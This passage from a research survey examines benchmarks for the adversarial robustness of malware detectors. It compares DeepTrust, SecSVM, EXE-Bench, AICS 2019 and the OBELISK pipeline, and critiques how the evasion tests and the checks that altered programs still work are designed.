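| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

DREBIN and SecSVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that Demontis and colleagues developed, served as baselines. SVM-CB limits the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time. C-PCT is a neural network designed to keep its earlier correct verdicts when it is updated.

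Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe DeepTrust's detection rate at 100 changes as 266% higher than the next-best detector's. The calculation is correct, but the rate is only 19.9%. About 75% of the malware that DeepTrust detected before the attack evaded it afterwards.

The false positive limit also allows classifiers to be compared at different false positive rates. DeepTrust flagged 49 of the 5,000 benign apps, one fewer than the maximum, while SecSVM flagged 22. A lower threshold would have let SecSVM detect more attacked malware. The difference in false positives is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since SVM-CB had almost as many as DeepTrust and did much worse. The 95% confidence interval for DeepTrust's true false positive rate is about 0.7% to 1.3%, so it may exceed the 1% limit on other apps.

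Boosted trees ranked first for robustness in EXE-Bench, but in Track 1, a version that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues trained on the DREBIN features detected only 0.2% of the malware after 25 changes. Attackers in EXE-Bench inserted content into files, which left many of the EMBER features largely unchanged, whereas those in Track 1 could choose which individual features to change. A robustness score for boosted trees therefore means little without details of the features and the attack.

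#### Why a score-guided attack may struggle with DeepTrust

DeepTrust uses two neural networks with the same structure. The first had stronger adversarial training, and the second had weaker training and gives fewer false positives. It classifies an app in three steps:

1. If the first network's score is at least 0.78, the app is malware.
2. Otherwise, the second network decides if its score is at least 0.5, which means malware, or if a separate anomaly detector supports its benign verdict.
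3. If neither condition holds, the first network decides after all, with a threshold of 0.5.

The attacker sees only the score from the network that made the decision. Suppose an added feature lowers the first network's score from 0.80 to 0.77, and the second network then takes over and returns 0.95. The attack may discard the change even though it was helping. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues consider this unpredictability a strength.

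DeepTrust's first network alone detected 47.0% of malware after 25 changes, more than DeepTrust did, but only 12.4% after 100. DeepTrust's advantage at 100 changes could arise because fewer altered vectors fool both networks, or because the attack is worse at finding them. The second would be a form of masking, like the useless gradients that some defences produce. An adaptive attack would try to lower both networks' scores at once. The competition used the same attack for every entry, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

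Comparing DeepTrust's sequential design with an average of two networks raises a similar problem with thresholds. In one example, the sequential version detected 40.1% of malware after 25 changes and the average detected 21.3%, but the sequential version also had a higher false positive rate (1.66% against 0.52%). With another pair of networks, which gives better evidence, the sequential version detected 21.1% after 50 changes, compared with 17.6% for its stronger network alone, and had fewer false positives.

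The designers also tuned DeepTrust for the test. When choosing the settings for adversarial training, they maximised

J = max(0, (TNR − 0.95) / 0.05) × (D₀ × D₂₅ × D₅₀ × D₁₀₀)^(1/4)

where TNR is the share of benign apps classified correctly and Dₖ is the detection rate after up to k changes, measured on part of their validation data. These are exactly the competition's budgets. Tuning for a published test is legitimate, but the results say less about attacks that work differently.

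### Real apps and the check that they still work

Track 2 gave a different ranking. DeepTrust was not an official entrant in this track, but its designers ran the same test on it.

| Detector | No attack | Feature vectors, 100 changes | Real apps, 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| C-PCT | 59.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
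| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

C-PCT was nearly last in Track 1 but came first among the official entrants in Track 2. Feature-space results were therefore poor predictors of how these detectors ranked against altered apps.

DeepTrust lost only eight of its detections in Track 2. The attack defeated DREBIN and SecSVM, but it may not have been strong enough for DeepTrust. The attack has to build a new app for every candidate, so a long search takes a lot of computation, and the score can still jump between networks. The 77.7% result is promising but needs confirming with an adaptive attack.

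The attack tries each possible change on a copy of the app and keeps only those that build without errors. This check shows only that each change can be built on its own, although Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues write that it ensures the altered apps are valid and functional. Two changes may conflict when combined, and an app that builds may crash or no longer do anything malicious.

EXE-Bench relies on the design of its changes to keep Windows programs working. Ponte and colleagues excluded one published attack tool because it is known to corrupt files. This is sensible, but a method that preserves behaviour in theory can still fail on unusual files or because of faulty code.

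A stronger check would run the original and altered programs in the same isolated environment and compare what they do. Some malware won't show its behaviour there even before it is altered. In the earlier tests of PAD-SMA, for example, only 76 of 100 unaltered apps passed the behaviour check. So a benchmark should start with programs that pass before the attack, then report the share of altered programs that evade detection and the share that both evade detection and still pass.

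Stability over time was also separate from robustness. DREBIN won Track 3 with an area under time of 0.793, just ahead of DeepTrust at 0.782, although DREBIN had detected none of the malware after 100 changes in Track 1.

### Earlier contests

MIT Lincoln Laboratory organised the AICS 2019 challenge in connection with a workshop on AI and cyber security, and kept the attacks secret from the entrants. *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the challenge's data. Entrants had to sort Windows malware into five classes, such as worms and trojans, using counts of the system calls each program made. The organisers provided 12,536 training samples and 3,133 test samples, some of them attacked, and withheld the test labels.

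Keeping the attacks secret prevented entrants from tuning their models to them, but entrants could identify some of the attacked samples in the first test set because they contained negative values, which are impossible for counts. The organisers had to replace the test set.

*A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) reports that the winning entry was 76.02% accurate. But 69% of the training samples belonged to one class, so if the test set had a similar mix, always guessing that class would have been about 69% accurate. The accuracy also combines attacked and unaltered samples, so it isn't a robustness score. The organisers didn't know how the entrants' defences worked, so they couldn't adapt their attacks to them.

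In the 2021 phishing track of the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, people competed to evade detectors that stayed fixed. Human attackers can change their methods when one fails, which a fixed set of automated attacks can't do. But the results depend on who enters and how much time entrants spend, which makes them harder to reproduce.

### Scoring a model or the whole pipeline

EXE-Bench and the Android competition treat the detector as a single unit. A commercial antivirus product usually has several stages, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built an open system with three stages, called OBELISK, to measure how much this matters:

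1. A set of 236 signatures flags known malware, and a list of hashes lets through known Windows files.
2. Boosted trees on EMBER features classify the remaining files.
3. A transformer called Nebula examines a report of what the program does in an emulator, which imitates Windows. Producing the report takes about eight seconds.

In the standard version, every file that the first two stages don't resolve goes to the emulator, including most benign programs. The average time is at least four seconds per file. The faster versions add a second threshold. They classify a file as benign if the trees' estimated probability of malware is δ or lower, and as malware if it is 1 − δ or higher. Only files in between go to the emulator.

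The researchers tested the standard version and 36 faster ones, all with a false positive rate of about 1%. They considered four kinds of attacker, who knew nothing about the system, only the signatures, only the trees, or both the signatures and the trees. They attacked 700 malicious files by inserting benign content or adding bytes at the end, and counted a file as evading detection if any of the attacks available to a given attacker succeeded.

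For the standard version, the signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. Testing the trees alone would not have measured this protection, and testing the whole system only against an attacker who didn't know the signatures would have overstated it.

The faster versions were generally easier to evade. To avoid the emulator, the attacker has to bring the malware probability down to 0.01% at the smallest δ, but only to 3.7% at the largest. One of the fastest versions used the largest δ and trained each stage only on files that the earlier stages hadn't resolved. It still detected about 96% of unaltered malware, so it would have done well on a benchmark that measured only accuracy and speed, but its third stage stopped almost nothing under attack.

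Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues didn't attack the third stage because they found no stable public tools for it. They also transferred attacks from the first two stages instead of optimising against the whole system, since each query could take several seconds. They acknowledge that this gives an upper bound on robustness, but argue that it strengthens their comparison between versions. It may not, because the standard version relies most on the third stage, and a direct attack might reduce that version's advantage.

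A benchmark should score both the model alone and the full pipeline. The pipeline score is closer to what a user experiences, and the model score shows how much protection remains if an attacker learns to avoid the signatures. A practical approach would be to publish a standard pipeline and let researchers replace one stage at a time. The results should show which stage stopped each attack, both when the attacker knows the signatures and when they don't. They should also include the time per file under attack, because attacks that evade the early stages send more files to the slow emulator.

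### What the benchmarks fix and what they leave open

| | EXE-Bench | Android, Track 1 | Android, Track 2 | AICS 2019 | OBELISK tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Same files for all | Same training and test apps | Same training and test apps | Same samples, hidden test labels | Same files for all |
| False positive rate | 1%, except for the 24 certifiable detectors | At most 1% | At most 1% | No benign files | About 1% for the whole system |
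| Unit | Edit distance | Features changed | Features changed | Unknown to entrants | No common unit |
| Attack | Three kinds, up to 500 queries | Score-guided search | Score-guided search | Hidden from entrants | Two kinds, four levels of knowledge |
| Adaptive testing | No | No | No | No | Partly: the attacker may know the first two stages |
| Check that programs work | By design of the changes | None, only vectors | Each change builds without errors | None, only features | By design of the changes |

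None of these benchmarks includes an attack designed for each defence, and none requires evidence that the altered programs still carry out their malicious behaviour. A fixed set of attacks can't be tailored to each new defence. One solution to this first problem is to give a separate team each leading entry's code and trained parameters for a set period, then publish the lowest detection rate that anyone achieves. Because a stronger attack could lower that rate further, the score should remain open to correction.

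Organisers could settle several other points without new research. They could set every detector to the same false positive rate on benign files its designers haven't seen, and fix the budgets before testing. For each malicious file, they could publish the smallest change that evaded each detector and the attack that found it. Other researchers could then draw the curve on whatever scale they needed, add new attacks without rerunning old ones, and see whether a detector's rank depended on 4 KB changes or 4 MB ones.
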